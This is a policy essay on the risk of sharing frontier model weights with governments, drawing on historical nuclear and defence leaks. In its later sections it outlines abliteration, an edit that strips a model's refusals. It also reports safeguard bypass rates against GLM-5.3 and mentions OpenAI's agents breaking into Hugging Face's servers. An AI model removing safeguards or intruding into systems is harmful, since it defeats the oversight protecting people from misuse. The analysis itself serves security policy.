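Governments have also lost some of the secrets they guarded most carefully. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen records on 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for background checks. The forms, which the government used to vet applicants, listed relatives, debts and foreign contacts. This information would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit inside a secure laboratory.

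Vetting does not stop every insider either. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, copied a large store of classified documents from the NSA and gave them to journalists. The network's isolation didn't stop him because he worked inside it.

The closest parallel to stolen weights is a theft from the CIA in 2016. An employee copied the agency's hacking tools, which are also digital files that work for whoever has them. The agency found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. A CIA task force concluded that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency lacked effective controls on removable drives. It estimated that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is larger than any plausible estimate of GPT-4's weights, and an agency that can't narrow the range would struggle to tell whether a model had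 been taken too. The NSA also lost hacking tools, one of which helped the WannaCry attack spread in 2017.

Other breaches came through suppliers. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, which counts in the government's favour. But the government relied on Microsoft for its email, and Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models.

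Suspected breaches continued in 2026. The New York Times reported on 4 December that China-linked hackers had probably broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and systems at the Agriculture Department. They appear to have used Artex, a free AI tool that automates the steps of an intrusion. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the CIA case involved no classified information, and China denies responsibility. No agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, some at federal civilian agencies.

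A joint American and Canadian advisory from December 2025 said that Chinese-linked hackers had used malware called Brickstorm to keep long-term access to government bodies and technology companies, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say*. They stayed in one company's network for at least 17 months. At the illustrative rate of 100 kilobytes a second, they could have copied a one-terabyte file four times in that period if no one had noticed the traffic.

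Allied governments have similar records. The Washington Post reported in August 2023 that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defence networks, and that the NSA had discovered this in 2020. Japan's government would not confirm that any information had leaked. In February 2024 the Dutch intelligence services reported finding Chinese malware on a network that the armed forces used for research. The damage was limited because the network had fewer than 50 users and was separate from the ministry's main systems. The Dutch later found that the same campaign had infected at least 20,000 devices from one manufacturer, and that its targets included dozens of Western governments. In May 2024 the British government disclosed that intruders had reached the names and bank details of up to 272,000 military personnel through a payroll contractor.

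This evidence doesn't give a government breach rate that can be fairly compared with a developer's. Governments have guarded secrets for generations with millions of staff, while the leading AI companies have had weights worth a state's attention for only a few years. Governments also keep some breaches secret, so their record of protecting classified material looks better than it is.

In these breaches, outsiders mostly got into email, personnel files and other unclassified systems, while the best-documented losses from classified networks, Snowden's documents and the CIA's tools, came from insiders. Japan is the main exception. A copy of the weights on a classified network would probably be safe from the methods used in most of these breaches, but the people who run the network could still steal it. A copy in an ordinary ministry would be exposed to both outsiders and insiders.

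### What a government copy adds if the developer is already exposed

If developers' security is at about SL3, a capable state may well steal the weights from them anyway, so giving a government a copy raises the overall chance of theft by less than the chance of theft from that government. The table shows this increase for invented yearly chances, assuming that thefts from the developer and the government are independent.

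| Attacker | Developer alone | With a well-run government copy | With a poorly run government copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 50% | 55% (government 10%) | 80% (government 60%) |
| Criminal group | 2% | 2.5% (government 0.5%) | 21.6% (government 20%) |

The well-run copy adds five percentage points to the risk of theft by the state and half a point to the risk of theft by the criminals. The poorly run copy adds 30 points to the risk of theft by the state. That figure is probably too high because it assumes that attacks on the developer and the ministry succeed or fail independently, whereas methods that beat the developer would often work on a careless ministry too.

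The more worrying result is at the bottom right of the table, where the risk of criminal theft rises almost elevenfold because the developer's defences can stop most criminals and the ministry's cannot. A state that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself, but a criminal group may sell the weights or post them online. A poorly protected copy therefore changes who is likely to end up with the weights, even when a strong state could probably have stolen them from the developer.

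The claim that developers are already insecure is therefore a reasonable defence of sharing weights, but only with governments that would protect them at least as well as the developers do. It does not justify sharing with an ally below SL3, and it stops being a good defence as developers improve. Suppose a developer reduces its risk of theft by a strong state from 50% to 5%, the sort of change the SL5 Task Force hopes for by the end of the decade. A government copy with a 10% risk, which used to add five percentage points to the total risk, now adds 9.5 and accounts for about two-thirds of it. The government's security has not changed, but its copy is now the easier one to steal. To avoid this, allies would have to improve at the same pace as the developers or delete copies that no longer meet the standard, and the developer would have to take their word that they had done so.

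## What happened when allies shared nuclear and military secrets?

Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the atomic bomb for the American-led Manhattan Project, began admitting scientists from Britain at the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, accepted Britain's assurance that British security had cleared them all, but one was a Soviet spy.

### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

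Britain had a strong claim to a place in the Manhattan Project. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists working in Britain, argued that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium. Britain shared its research with the United States, which was at first less committed to the idea. The American effort later overtook the British one, and in 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec that made Britain the junior partner. Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, counts only 19 British mission members at Los Alamos, several of whom led research groups.

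Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Peierls recruited him for the British bomb project and vouched for him. The authorities cleared him despite concerns from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, explain that Britain cleared many scientists with similar politics because winning the war came first. By the end of 1941 Fuchs had offered his services to Soviet intelligence, and soon began passing it British research.

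Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project in New York in late 1943 and moved in August 1944 to Los Alamos, where he worked on the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. He met a courier, Harry Gold, in New York and New Mexico. *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books includes his own list of what he handed over at one of these meetings, including the principle of detonation and everything he then knew about making a bomb from nuclear material.

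The Americans never checked Fuchs themselves. According to an FBI file, the Manhattan Project did not ask the bureau to investigate him or any other member of the British mission. When he visited the United States again in 1947, the new Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American programme, cleared him 16 days after the date of a British letter asking it to. In 1950 the commission explained that it accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones. MI5 investigated Fuchs after he returned to Britain but found nothing incriminating, because he had stopped meeting his Soviet contacts for a while.

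American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by deciphering Soviet messages. The FBI says that in August 1949 it matched a document in those messages to him and soon told the British. He confessed in January 1950, and in March a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

The FBI had to wait until 20 May to question him, more than three months after his arrest. British rules barred outsiders from interviewing a prisoner before trial unless he asked for it, and the Home Office kept refusing after the trial. The bureau complained that the delay had seriously hindered its search for his American contacts. If a secret leaks from an ally that holds a copy, that ally controls the investigation, while the other holders urgently need to know what the thief took and who helped him.

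### Was the ally to blame?

Three of the four people now known to have spied at Los Alamos were Americans whom the United States had chosen itself. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, volunteered to spy for the Soviets in 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed information through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Oscar Seborer, an army electrical technician from New York, worked on the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators. The fourth spy was Fuchs, and after his arrest Senator John Bricker said he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at the laboratory at the same time, and none of them knew the others were spying.

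Soviet intelligence had hundreds of American sources during the war. The US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995) therefore concludes that it is highly unlikely anyone could have kept spies out of the project. Los Alamos would almost certainly have leaked secrets even with an all-American staff.

Still, the British mission was risky for its size, with one spy among 19 people. If the American staff numbered, say, 2,000, three spies would make a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, a group of 19 would include a spy only about 3% of the time, so bad luck is a poor explanation, although the comparison depends on one man. MI5 also knew of allegations about his politics that the Americans never saw.

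*The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) concludes that Fuchs's information was also almost certainly the most useful of the four spies', because he had played a major part in developing the implosion bomb while Seborer saw only a small part of the work. Department of Energy historians estimate that all the espionage together brought the first Soviet test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Nuclear Museum's *Klaus Fuchs* cites experts who credit Fuchs alone with one to two years. If both estimates are about right, most of the gain came through the ally. But these are historians' judgements, and the true figure depends on how fast Soviet scientists would have worked without help.

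The British mission probably added little to the chance of a leak but a lot to the value of what leaked. The effect on value would be much weaker with model weights. The Soviets gained from having both Fuchs and Hall because Fuchs knew more, and Hall's material confirmed and supplemented his. A copy of the weights is equally useful whether it comes from a junior administrator or the chief scientist.

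Some leaks had nothing to do with the decision to let the British into the Manhattan Project. Soviet intelligence first heard about the idea of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the project existed, probably from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official. Cairncross later denied it. Other leaks came through Canada, where Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on a reactor. He visited the project's Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and passed on what he had learned in February 1945. Because the project let its partners' scientists visit, the Soviets could find out about work in Chicago without having a spy based there.

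After the war the United States stopped sharing classified nuclear weapons research with Britain, and members of the mission could no longer read their own reports. The ban came years before anyone exposed Fuchs, so his spying did not cause it. His arrest led to the suspension of atomic talks between the United States, Britain and Canada, according to *What’s the Context?* (2020), a British government history post. The post adds that American spies had made it harder to blame Britain alone. The British government then introduced positive vetting, a more intrusive check on anyone doing atomic work, partly to reassure Washington.

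### A Dutch subcontractor loses German designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the company Urenco by treaty in the early 1970s. Urenco enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the type that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Its centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and they can make both reactor fuel and material for a bomb. All three governments had to protect the technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American research institute.

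Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, never worked for any of those governments. In May 1972 he took a job at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, sets out what followed:

- Within a week Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. He went back many times.
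- In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services.
- Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, and left him alone with them for 16 days.
- In October 1975, as the Dutch authorities grew more worried about him, his employer moved him away from enrichment work.
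- On 15 December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

Khan stole German centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, so nothing the German or British authorities did to protect their own sites could have prevented the theft. Any one partner's contractor could lose the secrets of all three countries. The Carnegie Endowment reports that agents of Iraq also stole Urenco technology.

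Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started at FDO, because he kept asking about matters outside his job. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could follow what he did next. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, gave a similar account in an interview reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned.

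A Dutch government working group could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). A 1979 report, which the government kept from parliament, had concluded that Khan could have gathered all the centrifuge knowledge FDO held. A Dutch radio programme made this public in 2005 (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). The centrifuge equipment that inspectors saw in Libya is better evidence than either report. Diplomats told the press that it was clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch and German partners (Los Angeles Times, *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*).

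Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Around then Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed so that he could sell the rest. Iran received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges from 1997 and later ordered parts for 10,000 of a better type. North Korea probably received drawings and old machines, though the dates are uncertain. Western intelligence services had watched Khan's buying for years but missed when he started selling.

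A state that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself, but its officials may pass them on anyway. Technology from Khan's single theft eventually reached four countries, and he reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya alone. Pakistan's government maintains that he acted without its knowledge, but outsiders have doubted this because military officers travelled with him to North Korea.

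### The aerospace firm with one IT manager

The United States led the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, which several allied countries helped to pay for and build. In July 2016 an attacker broke into an aerospace engineering firm in Adelaide that had about 50 employees and was four levels of subcontracting below the main defence contractors. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, learned of the breach that November and described it publicly in October 2017.

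The attacker took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, the P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft, the C-130 transport plane, a guided bomb and several Australian naval ships. According to iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans*, an ASD official said the attacker had "full, unfettered access" to the firm's systems. Graham Cluley's *F-35 fighter jet secrets stolen from Australian defence contractor in ‘extensive’ hack* quotes the official threat report, which describes how the attacker entered through an internet-connected server and then used administrator passwords to move to other machines. The attacker was still active on the network when the investigators examined it.

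One person ran all the firm's IT, according to Technology Decisions' *'Alf' stole 30 GB of sensitive military data*. The firm had not updated its software for a year, and some of its internet-facing services still had their default usernames and passwords, "admin/admin" and "guest/guest". A system like this would struggle to meet even SL1, RAND's lowest security level. American arms export rules nevertheless covered the data, and the firm held a certificate to handle it. The ASD official said that applying for the certificate usually meant answering two or three pages of basic questions, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*.

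The thief's gain is much less clear than in the nuclear cases. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the data was unclassified and the defence minister said the attacker could have been a state, a criminal or someone working for a rival company. Nobody has shown publicly that the theft helped anyone build or defeat an F-35. The theft is good evidence of how far shared data can travel from the governments that agreed to share it, but weak evidence of how well governments protect their best secrets.

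A one-terabyte file of weights is about 33 times the size of the stolen data, but the attacker was inside the network for about four months before the ASD found out.

### The 1958 agreement

On 3 July 1958 the United States ended its ban on sharing nuclear secrets with Britain by signing an agreement that remains the basis of their nuclear cooperation. The prime minister told Parliament that it covered both the exchange of information needed to improve the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the sale of one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA (Atomic Energy)*). A 1959 amendment also let Britain buy weapon components.

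American officials shared information in stages. Fifteen days after the agreement took effect, the heads of the programme asked President Eisenhower to approve a first exchange. The US State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* shows that they had to list the information and that he had to find that sharing it posed no "unreasonable risk". The agreement also has a security annex covering staff and buildings, which the two governments later updated to reflect newer practice, according to Disarmament Diplomacy.

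Nobody has shown publicly that an American warhead design reached a hostile state through Britain under this agreement. That is a much better result than in the wartime project or at Urenco, and several things may explain it. Britain was the only recipient, it already had its own hydrogen bomb programme and secrets to protect, and it vetted its atomic staff more strictly after the Fuchs case. Through the Five Eyes partnership with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the two countries also shared intelligence about people trying to steal their secrets.

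British naval secrets did leak in the same period. In 1961 a British court convicted five members of a Soviet spy ring that had taken documents from an underwater weapons establishment at Portland. The agreement may have held because its designs were better protected than the navy's other secrets, or a theft may have gone undiscovered, and the public record is not enough to tell which.

### American bombs on allied bases

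The United States also keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries, where allied pilots train to drop them in a war. It has never given those allies the bombs to keep. American personnel guard them, and an allied aircraft can use one only after the American president authorizes it.

In the early years this separation was often weak. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 were alarmed to find armed allied aircraft on alert with a lone American sentry beside them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. Without the right code, nobody can set off the bomb in the normal way, and later versions of the lock shut down after too many wrong attempts.

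Because of the locks, a security failure at an allied base need not become a nuclear disaster. In 2010 peace activists climbed into Kleine Brogel, a Belgian base that outside analysts believe holds American bombs, and reached the aircraft shelters before guards stopped them. Even if they had found a bomb, the locks would have kept them from using it.

This arrangement most resembles a developer running its model on a government's site, because the ally can use the weapon while the owner keeps possession of it. But a bomb is a single object, so its American guards, unlike the owner of copied weights, would be sure to notice a theft and could try to get the bomb back. Cryptographers have proposed locking weights so that several governments must consent to open them, but this protects a stored file better than a running model, which has to be unlocked to work.

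### How far the comparison holds

These cases are a biased sample because they include only discovered leaks. Security staff at Los Alamos opened letters and listened to telephone calls, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that they caught no spies there. According to Aftergood (2014), the Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, stated that no substantial amount of information had got out. Several sources who appear only under code names in decoded Soviet messages remain unidentified.

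| Theft | Where it happened | When the authorities knew | What the thief still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, from 1941 | Government projects in Britain and the United States | 1949 | Plutonium, factories, tests |
| Hall, from 1944 | US government laboratory | Early 1950s | The same |
| Seborer, wartime | US government laboratory | 1955, and historians only in 2019 | The same |
| Khan, by 1975 | Dutch subcontractor | Suspected at the time | Centrifuge parts, uranium, a bomb design |
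| F-35 data, 2016 | Australian subcontractor | About four months later | Unknown |

There is no count of the shared secrets that stayed safe, either. If allies had shared 20 secrets of this importance, three major leaks would be a failure rate of 15%. If they had shared 300, it would be 1%. Leaving out the successes makes sharing look more dangerous than it was, while leaving out undiscovered thefts makes it look safer. Nobody knows which error is bigger, so the cases can't be used to calculate the risk. They are more useful for showing how secrets get out.

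The harm is easier to compare. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design in 1945, but they still needed four years to test a bomb, which was nearly identical to the first American one. Even with blueprints and a list of suppliers, Khan needed more than two years to enrich any uranium and about ten to make enough for a weapon. Libya had centrifuges from 1997 but never built a bomb. It had ordered about a million parts, enough for 10,000 centrifuges, and in October 2003 authorities stopped a ship carrying components for 1,000 of them. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

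Each of those steps took time, and other governments could detect or block it. A thief who already has suitable chips, as the strongest states do, can run stolen weights within days. A thief could therefore use a stolen model faster than states could use stolen nuclear secrets. But the theft may matter for less time. Khan was still selling designs from the 1970s after 2000, while newer models may make stolen weights obsolete much sooner.

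Weights also have a security advantage over bomb designs, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Fuchs carried much of what he stole in his head, where no search at the gate could have found it. Remote access also lets a researcher study a model closely without being able to copy it. Los Alamos could not restrict its scientists in this way, because they had to understand the bomb to design it.

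### Contractors and governments

Governments cannot blame their contractors for the worst of these losses. The four Los Alamos spies worked on government projects, and two governments had accepted Fuchs. The subcontractors at Almelo and Adelaide, by contrast, lost secrets because hardly anyone had checked whether they could protect them. Governments had set the rules in both of these cases, but they left Khan's employers to enforce the rule on clearance and relied on a short form in Adelaide.

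A subcontractor's security isn't always weaker than that of the government that hired it. The ASD official who described the year-old flaw in the Adelaide firm's software said it was not especially out of date by government standards. But a ministry with the same flaw would probably have had more than one person looking after its computers. Governments that own a secret also can't easily see the small firms that hold it. An American official who approved sharing F-35 data with Australia was unlikely to know the name of a company four contracts down.

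Both firms had the secrets because they needed them for their work. FDO could not have strengthened centrifuge parts without knowing how the machines worked, and an engineering firm can't work on aircraft without technical data. Most contractors at a government data centre, such as electricians and cooling engineers, would not need the weights to do their jobs. Governments could ban contractors from keeping copies with little disruption, which Urenco could not have done with its drawings.

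The exception is a commercial cloud provider. If a government rents space from one for its copy, the provider needs the weights on its machines. The agreement would be with a government, but a contractor would have the file, as was the case when Khan translated the German designs.

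## What would a leaked copy make possible, and for how long?

A thief with the weights of a frontier model has a finished product and needs only the computing power to run it, unlike a thief with centrifuge blueprints.

### Running the stolen model

Developers rarely publish the size of their best closed models, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of it. The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 on a base model with 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte per weight, the model takes up 700 gigabytes of memory. It would fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has about 1.1 terabytes of memory and costs several hundred thousand dollars. A thief could also rent one. A model five times as large would need four such servers.

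A criminal group could therefore run a frontier-size model for a few operators. A state that wanted to give the model to its whole army, or run thousands of copies at once, would need data centres. The founder of a security company said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that American firms had the most chips and China lacked the most advanced ones. But the Chinese company Z.ai already sells access to models of this size, so China could run a stolen one, though perhaps less widely than its owner does.

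Hacking needs little computing power. Researchers at Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two software flaws, one in the Chrome browser, and the model combined them into a working attack. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A thief with $100,000 could pay for about 4,900 attempts of that size, though many would fail.

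Nobody would be watching those attempts. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could not have banned or reported people using a stolen copy in the same way.

A thief can also remove the model's refusals without much training, using a technique called abliteration. The thief compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated". Anthropic's researchers abliterated GLM-5.3 and found that it refused less but could still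 do most of its normal tasks.

Further training can make a stolen model more capable too. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two months earlier. On 100 tasks that involved taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and GLM-5.2 at none, according to Kumari. Most of that gain presumably came from Z.ai's work after training the base. A thief could do the same kind of work on a stolen model that was more capable to begin with.

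### A secret copy and a published one

A rival state that steals the weights and keeps them secret could use the model to look for flaws in other countries' software, sort intercepted messages and help its weapons scientists. The owner still has the model, so the thief has caught up without necessarily getting ahead. If the thief publishes the weights, every other government and criminal group can get the same model, including those that could not have stolen it.

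*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to think publication is the worse outcome. It argues that superpowers can deter each other because each could sabotage the other's AI projects with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. It doesn't rely on deterrence against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and instead recommends that governments control access to chips and protect the weights of the most advanced models. Publishing the weights leaves only the chip controls, and a group needs few chips to run one copy.

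This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Few states would release an engineered virus that could spread to their own people, but a terrorist group might, so publishing a model that helps make one looks clearly worse than a state stealing it. The comparison is less clear for hacking, because an intelligence agency with thousands of trained staff could do far more with a stolen model than most criminals could with a published one. Theft, unlike publication, may also go unnoticed, and the owner can't deter a rival from using a model it doesn't know the rival has.

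Publishing weights also helps defenders. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar case for releasing GLM-5.3, saying that smaller security teams should have advanced tools too.

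A leak would give defenders no head start. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If the weights had leaked in the first week, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them. Even Z.ai, which had always planned to publish its weights, held them back for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

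### How soon the public catches up

A leaked model loses much of its value to thieves once anyone can download an equally good one. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding the earlier closed model that scores about the same as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. On its index of general ability, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

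Two government bodies have separately tested the hacking ability of AI models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier. That month the American testing body, CAISI, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered both general ability and hacking.

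| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |

AISI's short tasks were 70 problems of varying difficulty, and each model had five attempts at each. One of its long attacks ran through a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Until step 11, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a closed model from February, but then it stalled. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A stall could also mean either that the model lacked the hacking skill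 for the next step or that it couldn't keep to a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders.

DeepSeek's model may be further behind the best models than the headline figure of seven months when it comes to attacking company networks. In the simulated company network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not one of the best hacking models even when it came out.

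It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat on hacking. But Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose from three months to four.

A thief's head start is the time open models take to catch up with a newly released model, minus the model's age when he steals it. Suppose a government receives a model a month after release and a thief steals it three months later. If open models lag by four months, he gets no head start. If they lag by seven, he gets three months. Stealing a model before its release would give him longer. Giving governments only models more than seven months old would leave little worth stealing, but governments would also have little reason to want them.

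### GLM-5.3 and the independent checks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The figures in the table come from before open-weight models had caught up with those gains, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether they would.

In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete attacks on software by itself. On a test that uses flaws in part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

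Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so it has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but others have confirmed part of its claim. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so the two assessments roughly agree.

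Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, which would place GLM-5.3 before the April jump. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks that each required several dependent steps, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different set of tests.

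Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 may have been remembering some of its answers. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a test of finding flaws in open-source code, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that recognises a known flaw may be much less useful against software it has never seen. If other tests have the same problem, open models are further behind than their scores suggest.

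On the evidence so far, GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at turning a flaw into an attack but well behind the newest closed models at carrying out a whole operation. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had about a five-month lead over the public in turning flaws into attacks, and probably a longer one in carrying out whole operations.

### Gains that outlast the model

A theft could matter for longer than four to seven months. Those figures describe abilities that open models have already matched, so they are a poor guide to when open models will match an ability that only a closed model has. Open-weight developers might lack the necessary computing power, or might decide that a model is too dangerous to publish. A leak would then end a restriction that could otherwise have lasted for years.

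Five months can also be long enough to do permanent damage. If a stolen model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, an attack could happen before public models had the same ability. A state could use its head start to break into networks and stay there after the model is out of date. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare, and a theft could reduce that time to almost nothing.

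A thief can also use the model to speed up his own AI research. If a stolen model made a rival's researchers 50% faster for four months, they would do six months' work. Even after the model became obsolete, they would be two months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two extra months of progress would let the rival train an equally good model with about 16% less computing power. If the stolen model tripled the researchers' speed, they would gain eight months and need only half the computing power.

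These figures assume that the supply of researchers limits the pace of research. If a rival is short of chips for experiments, a stolen model would speed up its research much less. But the rival could also use its improved methods to build a better research model, which would add to the gain.

A thief with lasting access to a holder's network can also steal each new version as it arrives, so open models would never catch up with his copy.

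### Stolen methods and copied answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives an attacker some of the benefit of stolen weights without a break-in. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved the claim, and similar test scores are weak evidence that one model learned from another.

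Attackers still have a reason to steal weights because query limits slow distillation (training a student model on another model's outputs), and the student usually learns only part of what the original can do. A stolen copy has no query limits, so theft also makes distillation easier. An attacker who can't run a very large model cheaply could use a stolen copy for a few weeks to train a smaller one.

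A rival might prefer to steal the methods developers use to train their models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to do this, compared with the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND listed in 2024. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal a method. The people they consulted thought human spying was highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

| What the attacker gets | What he still needs | What ends the advantage |
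|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model | An equally good public model |
| Training methods | Data, and many chips for training | Rivals discover or publish the methods |
| Answers for distillation | Chips for training, and a model to train | Better public models, or the developer closes the accounts |

Weights are far more valuable than methods to a criminal group, which couldn't afford to train a frontier model even if it knew how. A state with large data centres may prefer the methods, because it can reuse them on every later model. At the rate RAND reports, a year of improvements in methods would cut the computing power needed for a given result by almost two thirds.

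Officials can run a finished model without knowing how the developer trained it. Giving a government a copy therefore exposes the weights but adds little to the risk that someone steals the training methods, except those a thief can work out from the weights. A joint project in which scientists from several countries trained a model would expose both the weights and the methods. It would be closer to the British mission at Los Alamos, whose members had to know how the bomb worked.

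### When a government passes the model on

A government with its own copy can spread the model without anyone stealing it. It might give the weights to its armed forces, a defence contractor or another ally that the developer never agreed to supply. A new government might drop the restrictions its predecessor accepted. Officials might also sell copies without permission, as Pakistan says Khan did with centrifuges.

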